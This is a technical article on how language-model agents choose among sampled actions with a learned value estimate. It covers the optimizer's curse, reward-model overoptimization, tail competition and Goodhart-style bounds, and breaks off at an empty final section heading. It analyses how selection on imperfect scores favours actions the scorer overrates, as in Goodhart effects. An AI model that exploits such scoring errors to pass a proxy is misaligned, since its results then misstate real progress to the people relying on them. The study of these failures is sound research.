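# Choosing among actions sampled from a language model with a learned value estimate: reliability and failure modes

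## How an agent picks one of several sampled actions

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act on something, such as a command line, a web browser or a robot arm. The model receives a task and a record of events so far and writes out an action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record, and calls the model again. Because the model samples its output from a probability distribution, the same agent can finish a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) shows that if 80% of decisions are right and the agent never recovers from a wrong one, a task of T steps succeeds with probability 0.8^T, which is about 11% for ten steps.

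In best-of-N action selection, the program samples N actions from the language model instead of one, a second component scores each, and the program carries out the one with the highest score. The language model is unchanged. Scoring errors may cause the program to pass over a good action, and because it always picks the highest score, it tends to favor actions whose scores are too high.

Choosing among sampled actions with a learned value function predates language-model agents. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) used this method for simulated robots, which have too many possible movements to list. A generative model of past behaviour proposed some movements, and a learned value function picked among them. *EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020) reduced the method to those two parts, and *Learning and Planning in Complex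 Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) extended it to planning ahead over sampled moves, including in Go.

### One turn of the loop

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents the procedure as a short algorithm. The agent's state is the text so far: the instructions, the task, every earlier action and whatever the environment returned. On each turn, the language model (the proposer) independently generates N candidate actions from this state. A selector reads the state and the candidates and returns one of them. The program runs the selected action, appends it and its output to the state, and discards the other candidates. The loop ends when the agent submits its work, runs out of time or fills the model's context window. Other papers call the selector a critic, a verifier, a reward model, a Q-function or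 a judge.

Take an agent whose task is to repair a Python package so that its tests pass. It has just run the tests, and one of them failed with an import error. With N = 4, the proposer returns these candidates (the numbers are made up):

| Candidate command | True chance of success | Selector's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file that raised the error | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Run the same test again | 0.40 | 0.45 |
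| Install a newer version of a library | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Submit the work as finished | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The installation scores highest, at 0.75, so the program installs the library. It adds the installer's output to the state, and the next turn starts on a machine that now has a different library. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) uses this case, a wrong package install, as its example of a command that hinders everything after it even though the model could have written a better one.

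### Values, advantage and coverage

The middle column requires a definition from reinforcement learning. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. The proposer is a policy. Combining it with a selector gives another policy, because the combination takes the same kinds of action with different frequencies.

The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The state value V(s) is the average return from state s when the policy chooses every action. The action value Q(s,a) is the average return from s when the first action is a and the policy chooses every action after that. Most agent tasks give no reward until the end, when a checker gives 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. In that case, with γ = 1, Q(s,a) is the probability of solving the task after taking action a in state s.

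So the middle column holds Q for the proposer: the chance of success if the agent runs this command now and the proposer, without any selector, handles every later turn. Suppose that in this state the proposer only ever writes these four commands, each a quarter of the time. Then V(s) is their average, 0.35. The advantage of an action is the difference,

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

which comes to +0.35 for reading the file and −0.15 for installing the library. In this turn, then, the selector did worse than a random pick would have done on average. The winning estimate was also 0.55 above the true value, and that excess is the overestimation of the chosen action.

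Coverage is the probability that the proposer's candidates include a good action. If reading the file is the only good action, coverage is 25% with one draw, 68% with four (1 − 0.75⁴) and 90% with eight. These probabilities are hard to obtain for real tasks. Kang and colleagues had no labels for which commands were good, so they tested coverage indirectly by using a much stronger model as the selector and checking whether the agent solved more tasks.

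### Where the scores come from

The most direct way to approximate Q is regression on final outcomes. Developers run the proposer to the end of many tasks, record success or failure, and train a network to predict that result from the state and action at each turn. A squared-error loss pulls the prediction towards the average result, which is Q. Zainullina and colleagues did this with about 80,000 attempts at software issues. They replaced the output layer of a 70-billion-parameter language model with one that produces a single number, and read that number at the end of each of the agent's turns. The labels are noisy because a sensible early command gets a 0 if the attempt later fails for an unrelated reason. To reduce this noise, the team used TD(λ), which blends the final result with the network's own predictions from later turns but introduces some bias.

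Q is defined for a particular policy, so values learned for one version of a proposer become out of date when further training changes it. Actor-critic methods deal with this by training the proposer (the actor network) and the value estimator (the critic network) together. The critic estimates the value of what the actor does, and the actor shifts towards actions that the critic scores highly. Zainullina and colleagues coupled the two less tightly. They improved their proposer in rounds by fine-tuning it on its own successes, kept the attempts from every round, and included the proposer's version in the critic's prompt so that one critic could estimate values for several proposers.

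Implicit Q-learning starts from a different worry. Ordinary Q-learning updates the value of an action by looking at the best action available in the next state. When the training data are a fixed set of recordings, that best action may be one that nobody ever tried, with a wildly inflated estimate. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid asking about such actions at all. They fit a separate network V(s) to the Q-values of recorded actions with what they call an expectile loss:

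loss = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The indicator 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise, so an action better than V(s) gets weight τ and a worse one gets weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 the best fit is the average, and raising τ increases it. For the four true values in the example, V is 0.35 at τ = 0.5, 0.44 at τ = 0.7 and 0.58 at τ = 0.9, and it approaches the maximum of 0.70 as τ approaches 1. The Q-network then learns, with an ordinary squared error, to predict the immediate reward plus γ times V of the next state. Kostrikov and colleagues use separate networks for V and Q because a high value may come from luck in how the environment responded rather than from a good action. The squared error averages over that luck, and the asymmetric loss applies only to the choice of action.

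In *Best-of-Q*, Biré, Santos and Yuan (2026) trained a selector for web agents this way, leaving the proposer frozen and fitting only a small network of about 11 million parameters. They used τ = 0.8 for data from GPT-4.1. Data from two weaker proposers contained more failures, and a high τ made the estimates overconfident there, so they used 0.7. The method assumes better-than-average choices later on, so it does not estimate the proposer's own Q. Its protection covers only training, because at run time the selector has to score freshly sampled commands, some of which may resemble nothing in the recordings.

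Other selectors learn from comparisons instead of estimating a success probability. A person or a stronger model marks the better of two candidate actions for the same state, and the selector, called a preference model, learns to predict those choices. Kang and colleagues collected 117,000 comparisons from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, and fine-tuned a copy of their nine-billion-parameter proposer on them. Their program compares candidates in pairs and ranks them by how often and how clearly they win. Comparing every pair takes six comparisons for four candidates and 28 for eight.

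The last option, asking an existing language model to judge, needs no training. Bhandari and colleagues show the model the transcript and the N candidates, without the proposer's private reasoning, and ask it to pick the candidate most likely to make real progress. They also tell it to penalise premature submission and repeating failed commands. In one task, the agent had to write an interpreter for the MIPS processor. On turn 28, the selector, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, picked the only one of eight candidates that wrote a first draft of the required file, while the other seven continued investigating.

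How the model is asked to judge the candidates also matters. Showing them all at once takes a single call, but Kang and colleagues point out that the joint decision gets harder as the list grows. Scoring each candidate separately is easy to run in parallel, but the scores must be comparable across different kinds of action, such as a command that diagnoses a fault and one that attempts a repair. Pairwise comparison gives the model a shared reference and requires the most calls.

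### Why exact values cannot make the agent worse

If the selector had the proposer's exact Q, best-of-N could not lower the agent's expected return from any state. Bhandari and colleagues give the textbook proof for a selector that can choose from all possible actions, and the proof also works for N samples with a small change to its first step.

Let V_k(s) be the expected return from s if the agent uses selection for the next k turns and then takes the proposer's actions without selection. V_0 is therefore the proposer's V.

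If the agent selects on one turn only, its expected return V_1(s) is the average of the largest among Q(s,a₁), …, Q(s,a_N). This largest value is at least Q(s,a₁), whose average is V_0(s) because a₁ is an ordinary draw from the proposer. So V_1(s) ≥ V_0(s) in every state.

An agent that selects for k + 1 turns and one that selects for k turns choose their first action by the same rule, so they have the same probabilities for the reward and next state. From the next state, the first agent's expected return is V_k and the second's is V_{k−1}. If V_k is at least V_{k−1} in every state, then V_{k+1} is at least V_k in every state. The first step established that V_0 ≤ V_1, so by induction V_0 ≤ V_1 ≤ V_2 and so on. When rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, or when tasks have a maximum length, these values converge to the value of the agent that selects on every turn.

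In the example, a selector with exact values and four draws would raise the chance of success from 0.35 to 0.59 by selecting on this turn alone. Where all candidates are equally good, the theorem guarantees only that selection does no harm. It also does not establish whether more candidates are better. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that a larger N is never worse, but they use a slightly different Q, which is the exact value of the agent that continues to choose among N candidates. At N = 1 that agent is the proposer, and as N grows it approaches the best policy built from actions the proposer has any chance of producing.

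### Two ways to miss a good action

Real selectors have inexact value estimates, and Biré and colleagues trace the remaining failures of such an agent to two causes: either the proposer never offered a good action, or it did and the selector chose another. In the example, 32% of the time none of the four samples is the command that reads the file, so no selector could choose it. More samples or a better proposer would help in those cases. When the command is among the candidates but the selector chooses the installation, only a better selector would help.

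Bhandari and colleagues measure both causes on the same scale. They define the gain from sampling as the average Q of the best candidate minus V(s), and the selection error as the average shortfall of the chosen candidate against the best one. The gain minus the selection error is the average advantage of the action the agent takes. With the scores in the table, averaged over all possible sets of four draws, the gain is 0.242 and the selection error is 0.254. The agent's average Q is therefore 0.34, slightly below the 0.35 it would have had with no selector. The selector ranks three of the four commands in the correct order, but its inflated estimate for the installation cancels the whole benefit of sampling, because it chooses the installation whenever that command is among the candidates. The same calculation extends from a single turn to a whole run, where the choices also change which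 states the agent reaches.

### Choosing before acting, or among finished attempts

An agent can also make N complete attempts, each in its own copy of the environment, and have a selector choose which one to keep. Zainullina and colleagues call this trajectory selection and use the same critic for it, since nothing follows the last action and Q there is just whether the attempt succeeded. The selector can use the output of every command, which is far more evidence than it has before a command runs. But it chooses too late to steer an attempt away from a bad command, and the method needs N environments. Bhandari and colleagues observe that when an agent works on somebody's laptop, the laptop is the environment, and it is not clear where the other copies would come from. Where copies are available, the agent can combine the two methods by selecting an action on every turn and then selecting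 among the finished attempts.

A more thorough agent would try each candidate action, observe the result, and go back before committing to one. Tree search works this way, but it requires an environment that a program can rewind. Zainullina and colleagues call an environment non-serializable if no program can save and reload its state at an arbitrary moment and each action alters it in place. Their main example is Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers and is commonly used for coding agents. Docker can save a running container through CRIU, but CRIU does not reliably preserve shared memory or the channels between processes, and background processes may return with the wrong identifiers. Replaying all earlier commands in a fresh container is slow and may not produce the same state, because timing and outside systems vary. Choosing an action before executing it avoids these problems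 because the rejected commands never run.

This limit has begun to ease. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox that saves its state while the agent waits for the language model's reply and can restore it by copying a frozen process. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to clone an entire running container, including its memory and processes, by letting the copies share memory until one of them changes it. This cut the time to clone a chip-layout program's session from 86.5 seconds to about one second, without administrator rights or a modified operating system. The tests covered two chip-design workflows, so it is unclear how well the method works for agents that repair software. Restoring a container also cannot undo effects outside it, such as an e-mail already sent or an order placed on a live website.

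## What random errors in the value estimate do as the number of samples grows

The proof that selection cannot make an agent worse requires exact values, but trained selectors have only estimates. In the mildest case, the errors in these estimates are random and unrelated to the action. Extra samples are then less useful and the winning estimate is too high, but selection still helps. This is no longer true when some kinds of action have larger errors than others. A selector that is right about 99% of proposals can then do harm if it has enough candidates.

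### Equal errors for every action

True values here are measured relative to the proposer's average, so their mean is 0. If the candidates' true values are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the selector adds to each one an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation e, the estimates are normally distributed with standard deviation √(s² + e²).

Let m(N) be the average of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 2.34 for 64. For other N, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives m(N) ≈ (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, which works for N from 2 to 100 million. The highest of N estimates is therefore √(s² + e²)·m(N) on average.

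Only part of that number is real. A high estimate can come from a good candidate with an accurate score or from an ordinary candidate with a lucky one. With normal distributions, the average true value behind an estimate of x is x times s²/(s² + e²), which is the share of the estimates' variance that comes from real differences between candidates. Multiplying the winning estimate by this share gives

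true gain = r·s·m(N), where r = s/√(s² + e²),

and the rest of the winning estimate is

overestimation of the chosen action = e²·m(N)/√(s² + e²).

The factor r is the correlation between the estimate and the true value. Arbuzov (2026) derives the same overestimation in *Decision System Engineering* for any procedure that keeps the top-scoring item, such as hiring or best-of-N, and calls s²/(s² + e²) the reliability of the scores.

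For s = 1 the formulas give:

| N | Gain with exact scores | True gain, e = 1 | Overestimation, e = 1 | True gain, e = 3 | Overestimation, e = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 2.93 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 4.05 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.74 | 6.67 |

When the errors are as large as the real differences (e = 1), half of the winning estimate is error, and when they are three times as large (e = 3), nine tenths of it is. Noise also wastes samples. With e = 3, choosing among 64 candidates brings a smaller gain than choosing among three with exact scores, which would bring 0.85. With e = 1, it brings about as much as choosing among 13 with exact scores. Still, more samples never hurt in this model. Both true-gain columns rise with N, and they would for any e, because r and s do not depend on N and m(N) keeps growing. Very noisy scores bring the gain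 close to zero but not below it.

Only errors that differ between candidates in the same state affect the choice. Arbuzov observes that a bias which raises every score by the same amount cannot change the winner. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this shared error as a separate term, which drops out of the choice. A critic can therefore greatly overestimate the chance of success on a task and still choose well among the actions within it. Conversely, a critic that predicts well which tasks will succeed may be of little use for choosing the next command, because r falls as the candidates' chances of success become more alike. If the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, r is 0.89 when the candidates' chances of success have a standard deviation of 0.2, but only 0.45 when that standard deviation is 0.05.

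Hu and Tang also checked the model against data. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type or solving school arithmetic problems, four rewrites at a time. They scored every rewrite on 600 test questions, picked the best one by its score on a small part of those questions, and then checked its score on the rest. When they used 16 questions for the selection, the winner's real advantage over the average rewrite was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the normal model's prediction of this fraction was off by 0.064 on average. This fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal curve with the actual distribution of rewrite quality. The normal version was too optimistic where a few rewrites were extremely bad. However, the scoring errors in this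 test came from which questions happened to be used for the selection, so they were much closer to pure chance than a trained critic's errors are.

### The optimizer's curse and shrinking

Decision analysts call this overestimation the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for analysts who estimate the value of several investments and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the recommended investment is worth less than its estimate on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints their examples. If all the alternatives are equally good, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates for three alternatives and 1.54 for ten, as the formula above gives with s = 0.

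The disappointment shrinks as the alternatives' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three alternatives with true values of −1, 0 and 1, and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, the disappointment is 0.21 and the analyst picks the best one 92% of the time. Smith and Winkler originally gave 0.22 for the first case, but corrected it in 2007 after finding a mistake in their simulation.

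The curse does not depend on normal distributions. Ben-Haim gives a proof in one line. Let a be the alternative with the highest estimate and b the one with the highest true value. Then

estimate(a) − true(a) ≥ estimate(a) − true(b) ≥ estimate(b) − true(b).

The first step holds because b has the highest true value, and the second because a has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the last expression is 0 on average, so the overestimation of a is at least 0 on average. This holds for errors with any distribution, even if they depend on each other. Smith and Winkler show with a small example that positively correlated errors weaken the curse. In the example, two alternatives are equally good, and each estimate is too high or too low by a fixed amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the winning estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always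 equal, it is too high half the time and correct on average.

Smith and Winkler correct for this by treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior expectation by Bayes' rule. In the normal model, this means multiplying each estimate's difference from the proposer's average by s²/(s² + e²). For e = 3 the factor is 0.1, so the highest estimate among 64 candidates shrinks from 7.4 to 0.74, which is the true gain.

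When every candidate has the same error spread, shrinking the estimates does not change which action the agent chooses, because it multiplies them all by the same number, which preserves their order. It corrects only the value the agent expects from the chosen action. This matters if the agent compares that expected value with something other than the candidates' estimates, such as a threshold below which it asks a person for help.

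A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post about this remedy, objected that it still requires a prior and knowing how noisy the estimates are. Both can sometimes be estimated from data. Hu and Tang estimated the shrinkage factor from how much the rewrites' scores varied and how often two rewrites disagreed on the same question. With 16 questions, the winners' measured advantages were on average 5.0 percentage points too high before shrinking and within 0.6 points of the truth afterwards, though the estimate from any single run was imprecise.

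### When some actions get larger errors than others

Another comment under the same post describes a case where shrinking the estimates does change the choice. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each has a label estimating how many. One box holds 50 coins, and its label is exact. The other nine hold 45 coins each, and the commenter produced their labels by adding the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die to the true number. The highest of these labels is 60, so someone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than they would from the box with the exact label.

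Shrinking the labels toward their average gives the right answer here. The nine noisy labels average 48.6, with a variance of about 71.5, and the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5. So only about 7% of a label's distance from the average is likely to be real, which puts the best noisy box at about 49.4 coins, just under 50.

The same problem arises when a program acts only if an alternative looks better than doing nothing, and the value of doing nothing is known more precisely than the values of the alternatives. Hu and Tang's loops work this way, keeping the current instruction unless a rewrite scores higher. Suppose every rewrite is worse than the current instruction by one standard deviation of the error. A single rewrite then scores higher by luck 16% of the time, and at least one of eight independent rewrites does so 75% of the time, so more candidates do more harm. This is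 consistent with the normal model, which compares selection with a random draw from the proposer, not with doing nothing. The situation is realistic, since only 4% to 39% of the rewrites in Hu and Tang's experiments were improvements after the first round.

A model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about the option it rates highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model whose average squared error on past data can be made arbitrarily small, yet whose top-rated option is worth nothing. That option lies in a rare region where the model is wrong, so the error barely affects the average but determines which option is chosen.

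For an agent, take the simplest version of such a blind spot. Suppose 1% of the proposer's actions are bad ones that the selector always rates highest. The agent carries out a bad action whenever at least one is among the candidates, which happens with probability

1 − 0.99^N.

If a value estimate has an independent 1% chance of badly misjudging each sampled action, the chance that it misjudges at least one of N actions is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 8% for N = 8, 47% for N = 64 and 92% for N = 256. A selector using this estimate could still be right 99% of the time in a test on ordinary proposals.

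Suppose that the selector scores the other 99% of actions exactly, that their true values are normal with s = 1, and that a bad action has a true value of −3. The average true value of the chosen action rises with N to a peak of about 1.1 near N = 11, then falls. At N = 64 it is −0.19, worse than the −0.03 average of a random draw, and at N = 256 it is about −2.6. The winning estimate keeps rising throughout. One rare kind of action that the selector badly overrates is enough to cause this overoptimization.

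How soon the success rate starts to fall as N grows depends mainly on how often the proposer generates bad actions that the value estimate overrates. If one draw in a hundred is such an action, the chance that the candidates include at least one reaches 50% at N = 69, or at N = 693 if the rate is one in a thousand. In the import-error example, where the overrated installation made up a quarter of all proposals, the agent's average chance of success peaks at 0.39 with two candidates and falls to 0.25 with eight.

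### How correct and incorrect candidates compete

The same rise and fall can occur without the extreme assumption of a blind spot that always wins. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) obtains it from random scores, as long as correct and incorrect candidates draw their scores from different distributions. The paper studies problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming exercises. Selection succeeds when the highest score among the correct candidates beats the highest score among the incorrect ones. If the proposer is right with probability p, there are about pN correct candidates and (1 − p)N incorrect ones. For large N, the result depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions, which describe how often each kind of candidate gets a very high score.

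Let p be the probability that a sampled candidate is correct, and w the probability that a correct candidate outscores an incorrect one. With two candidates, selection succeeds if both are correct or if only one is correct and it scores higher, so its accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p)w. This exceeds the single-candidate accuracy p exactly when w is above one half. If the scores are normally distributed, w is above one half exactly when correct candidates have the higher average score.

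For large N, Yano and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest of many draws. The largest of k draws from a normal distribution is roughly its mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 ln k). As k grows, the second term outweighs any fixed difference in means, so the kind of candidate with the wider spread of scores ends up winning. Together the two conditions produce four patterns:

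| Higher average score | Wider spread of scores | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | Correct candidates | Rises towards 1 |
| Correct candidates | Incorrect candidates | Rises, then falls towards 0 |
| Incorrect candidates | Correct candidates | Falls, then rises towards 1 |
| Incorrect candidates | Incorrect candidates | Falls towards 0 |

If the spreads are equal, the higher average also decides the outcome when N is large. Simulations with artificial, normally distributed scores, in which 5% to 50% of candidates were correct, reproduced all four patterns.

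The rise-then-fall pattern is the worrying one because the selector that produces it looks sound. It gives correct candidates higher scores on average, and a test on pairs of answers would confirm that. But its scores for incorrect candidates vary more, so with enough samples a few incorrect candidates score higher than any correct one. This could not happen in the earlier normal model, where every action had the same error spread.

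Yano and colleagues estimate the turnover by asking when the two highest scores meet. Write μ for the averages and σ for the standard deviations, with c for correct and w for incorrect. Setting μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln N) equal to μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln N) and solving for N gives

N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If the averages differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.4, N* is about 23. If the spreads differ by 0.3 instead, N* is about 260. Because such a small change shifts N* by a factor of eleven, an estimate of N* from a modest number of scores will be very uncertain. The formula also leaves out p, and N* is where the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one, which need not be the N with the highest accuracy.

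With an inexact selector, the probability of choosing a correct candidate rises slowly with the number of samples N, even when it eventually approaches 1. An exact selector fails only if no candidate is correct. If each candidate is correct with probability p = 0.3, that happens about 6% of the time with eight candidates and about once in eight billion times with 64. Yano and colleagues show that with an inexact selector and normally distributed scores, the failure rate falls roughly as a power of N instead of exponentially.

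### What real scores look like

To test the theory, Yano and colleagues used a public collection of 10,000 sampled answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems come from benchmarks in mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming. Six reward models scored the answers, and for each N the team simulated the selection 1,000 times, each time drawing N of the 10,000 answers.

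They report that correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 cases, which cover the six reward models on three combinations of a benchmark and a proposer. Incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16 of them. Among individual problems, about 71% met both conditions for rise-then-fall, and only 1.4% met those for the opposite pattern. The remaining figures imply steady improvement for about 18% of problems and steady decline for about 10%.

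Average accuracy over a benchmark can completely hide a decline on some of its problems. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smaller reward models, average accuracy rose from 32.6% at N = 32 to 37.3% at N = 8,192. Over the same range, accuracy on the problems where it turned down fell from 15.8% to 3.7%.

One probable reason the condition is so much more common than the collapse is that the turnover often lies beyond any realistic N. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, putting the reported average statistics into the formula gives a turnover at an N of about 22 for the reward model RAMO and more than 10¹⁶ for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on the same answers. These figures are rough because they combine many problems into one.

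The other reason is that variance measures spread in both tails, but only high scores can get an answer selected. On GSM8K, five of the six reward models produced scores with a longer tail on the low side for both correct and incorrect answers, so some of the extra variance of incorrect answers comes from very low scores, which are harmless. The scores also don't fit a normal distribution closely. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scoring Pythia-12B's answers to MATH, a set of competition problems, the normal distribution passed a standard goodness-of-fit test on 41% of problems for correct answers and 9% for incorrect ones. A skewed version of the normal distribution did better, passing on 56% and 41%. The general argument about tails also covers skewed distributions, but the turnover formula assumes normal ones.

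### Stopping before the turnover

If accuracy will fall after some N, the program should stop sampling there. Nobody knows at run time which candidates are correct, so Yano and colleagues' program estimates this from the scores. After each new candidate, it fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the distribution of the correct candidates' scores. If the other distribution has the larger spread and the estimated N* is no larger than the number of candidates drawn so far, the program stops and returns the best candidate. It never stops before 32 candidates, because the extreme-value approximation is too inaccurate for smaller numbers.

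The rule saves computation and recovers part of the lost accuracy. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B and a budget of 8,192 samples, it drew 28% fewer samples and left overall accuracy unchanged at 37.3%. On problems where accuracy rises and then falls as N grows, it raised accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9%. That is about half of the 16% that plain best-of-N reached at N = 256, so the rule often stops too late or not at all. Among the reward models with full figures, the best overall result was with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, where the rule raised accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0% with 32% fewer samples.

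The rule goes wrong when incorrect candidates have the higher average score. If they also have the larger spread, accuracy falls from the start, but the program treats them as correct and never stops early. If they have the smaller spread, accuracy would recover at large N, but the program may stop before it does. Yano and colleagues found this second case in 1.4% of problems. Requiring the two average scores to differ by at least 1 reduces this to 0.4%, but also cuts the share of problems where stopping could help from 71% to 57%.

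An agent that samples only four or eight commands per turn cannot use the rule, because the rule needs at least 32 samples and eight scores are too few to fit two distributions. Commands also do not divide neatly into correct and incorrect, and Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work. The diagnosis still applies to agents, so anyone who trains a selector for actions should check how widely its scores for bad actions vary, and especially how high the highest ones are, as well as whether it prefers good actions on average.

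### Errors with heavy tails

In the normal model, very large errors are extremely rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for financial returns and many other quantities that are occasionally huge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors make a large difference. They mainly study training a language model against a reward model with a penalty for drifting from the original model, but they also analyse a simpler procedure that keeps only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, and then raises the threshold. This procedure resembles best-of-N with a very large N.

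Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, and consider the candidates that score above a threshold. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value of these candidates returns to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises, so the agent ends up no better off than with a random draw. This happens because an extremely large sum of two such terms is usually due to one extreme term, which here is almost always the error. If instead the error has a tail as light as the normal distribution's and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the candidates above the threshold grows without limit, as in the normal model.

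A modified version of the blind-spot calculation imitates the heavy-tailed case by giving 1% of candidates an enormous random error, regardless of their true value, and scoring the rest exactly. The average true value of the chosen action peaks at 1.53 near N = 23, then falls to 1.23 at N = 64 and 0.22 at N = 256. Sampling beyond the peak therefore lowers the average, but never below that of a random draw.

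That floor holds for independent errors of any distribution. If a candidate's true value rises while its error stays fixed, its score rises, so its chance of winning cannot fall. Better candidates therefore win at least as often as worse ones, and the winners' average true value is at least the proposer's average. If a selector makes an agent's choices worse on average than random draws, its errors must depend on the quality of the action.

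Errors can depend on true value in subtle ways, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. True values follow a standard normal distribution. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 get a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all others get exact scores. The estimates are unbiased at every true value and the errors have light tails, yet the average true value of candidates scoring above a threshold still goes to 0 as the threshold rises, because the highest scores belong to mediocre candidates with large errors. The same mechanism produces Yano and colleagues' rise-then-fall pattern. They add that accuracy still improves under heavy tails if the correct candidates have the heavier upper tail.

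Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were close to normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high scores found only modest scores. This suggests that the errors also have light tails, but the team could not search all possible strings and tested texts rather than actions.

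Kwa and colleagues mention that using a reward with an upper bound is one way to prevent the heavy-tail failure in training. Squeezing the same scores into a bounded range does not help best-of-N, because the same candidate still has the highest score and the agent carries out the same action. A critic that outputs a probability can overrate an action by at most 1, but that is enough to rank a bad command first.

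Light-tailed errors that are independent of an answer's true quality should not produce overoptimization, yet earlier experiments with reward models found it. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors were not independent of quality. Answers with very high errors may have features that raise the reward model's score but make the answers worse.

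## What can be guaranteed when the errors are not random

The calculations so far assumed a distribution for the selector's errors, which someone running an agent rarely knows. At best they know the errors' typical size, perhaps from comparing value estimates with real outcomes for the actions the proposer usually writes. Several papers examine how much true improvement can be guaranteed from that size alone, whatever pattern the errors follow. A guarantee is possible when the selector mildly prefers high scores, but generally not when it always takes the highest of many.

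### How wrong the estimated gain can be

The simplest bound comes from *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), a paper about robot planners whose argument applies to any choice among N candidates. In a given state, candidate i has true value Qᵢ, estimate Q̂ᵢ and error eᵢ = Q̂ᵢ − Qᵢ. A selection rule picks candidate i with probability pᵢ. The weight wᵢ = N·pᵢ is how many times as likely the rule is to pick candidate i as a uniformly random choice would be. These weights average 1.

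A random pick among the candidates is just an ordinary draw from the proposer. The rule's true gain over it is the average of (wᵢ − 1)·Qᵢ across the candidates, and its estimated gain is the same average with Q̂ᵢ in place of Qᵢ. Subtracting one from the other gives

estimated gain − true gain = average of (wᵢ − 1)·eᵢ.

The numbers wᵢ − 1 add up to zero, so subtracting the candidates' average error ē from every error changes nothing:

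estimated gain − true gain = average of (wᵢ − 1)·(eᵢ − ē).

An error that all candidates share therefore drops out, whatever its size. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product of two lists of numbers is at most the product of their root-mean-square sizes. So

|estimated gain − true gain| ≤ σ·d, where d = √(average of (wᵢ − 1)²).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors across the candidates, and d measures how far the rule moves from the proposer. Best-of-N gives the winner a weight of N and every other candidate a weight of 0. The average of (wᵢ − 1)² is then ((N − 1)² + (N − 1))/N = N − 1, so d = √(N − 1).

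In the import-error example, suppose each of the four commands appears once among the candidates. The errors are −0.10, 0.05, 0.55 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.258. The winning installation command scores 0.2875 above the average estimate, but under the bound this figure could be wrong by up to 0.258 × √3 = 0.447. The bound therefore guarantees only that the agent loses no more than 0.16 relative to the average candidate, and its actual loss is 0.15.

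The example comes this close to the worst case because nearly all of the selector's error is on the command it picks. The bound is exact when the selector overrates the winner and makes the same error on every other candidate. That case is the blind spot from the previous section, so no better bound is possible from σ alone. With independent normal errors, the winner's error would average only 2.3 standard deviations even if it were always the largest of 64, compared with √63, or 7.9, in the worst case.

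### When any gain can be certified

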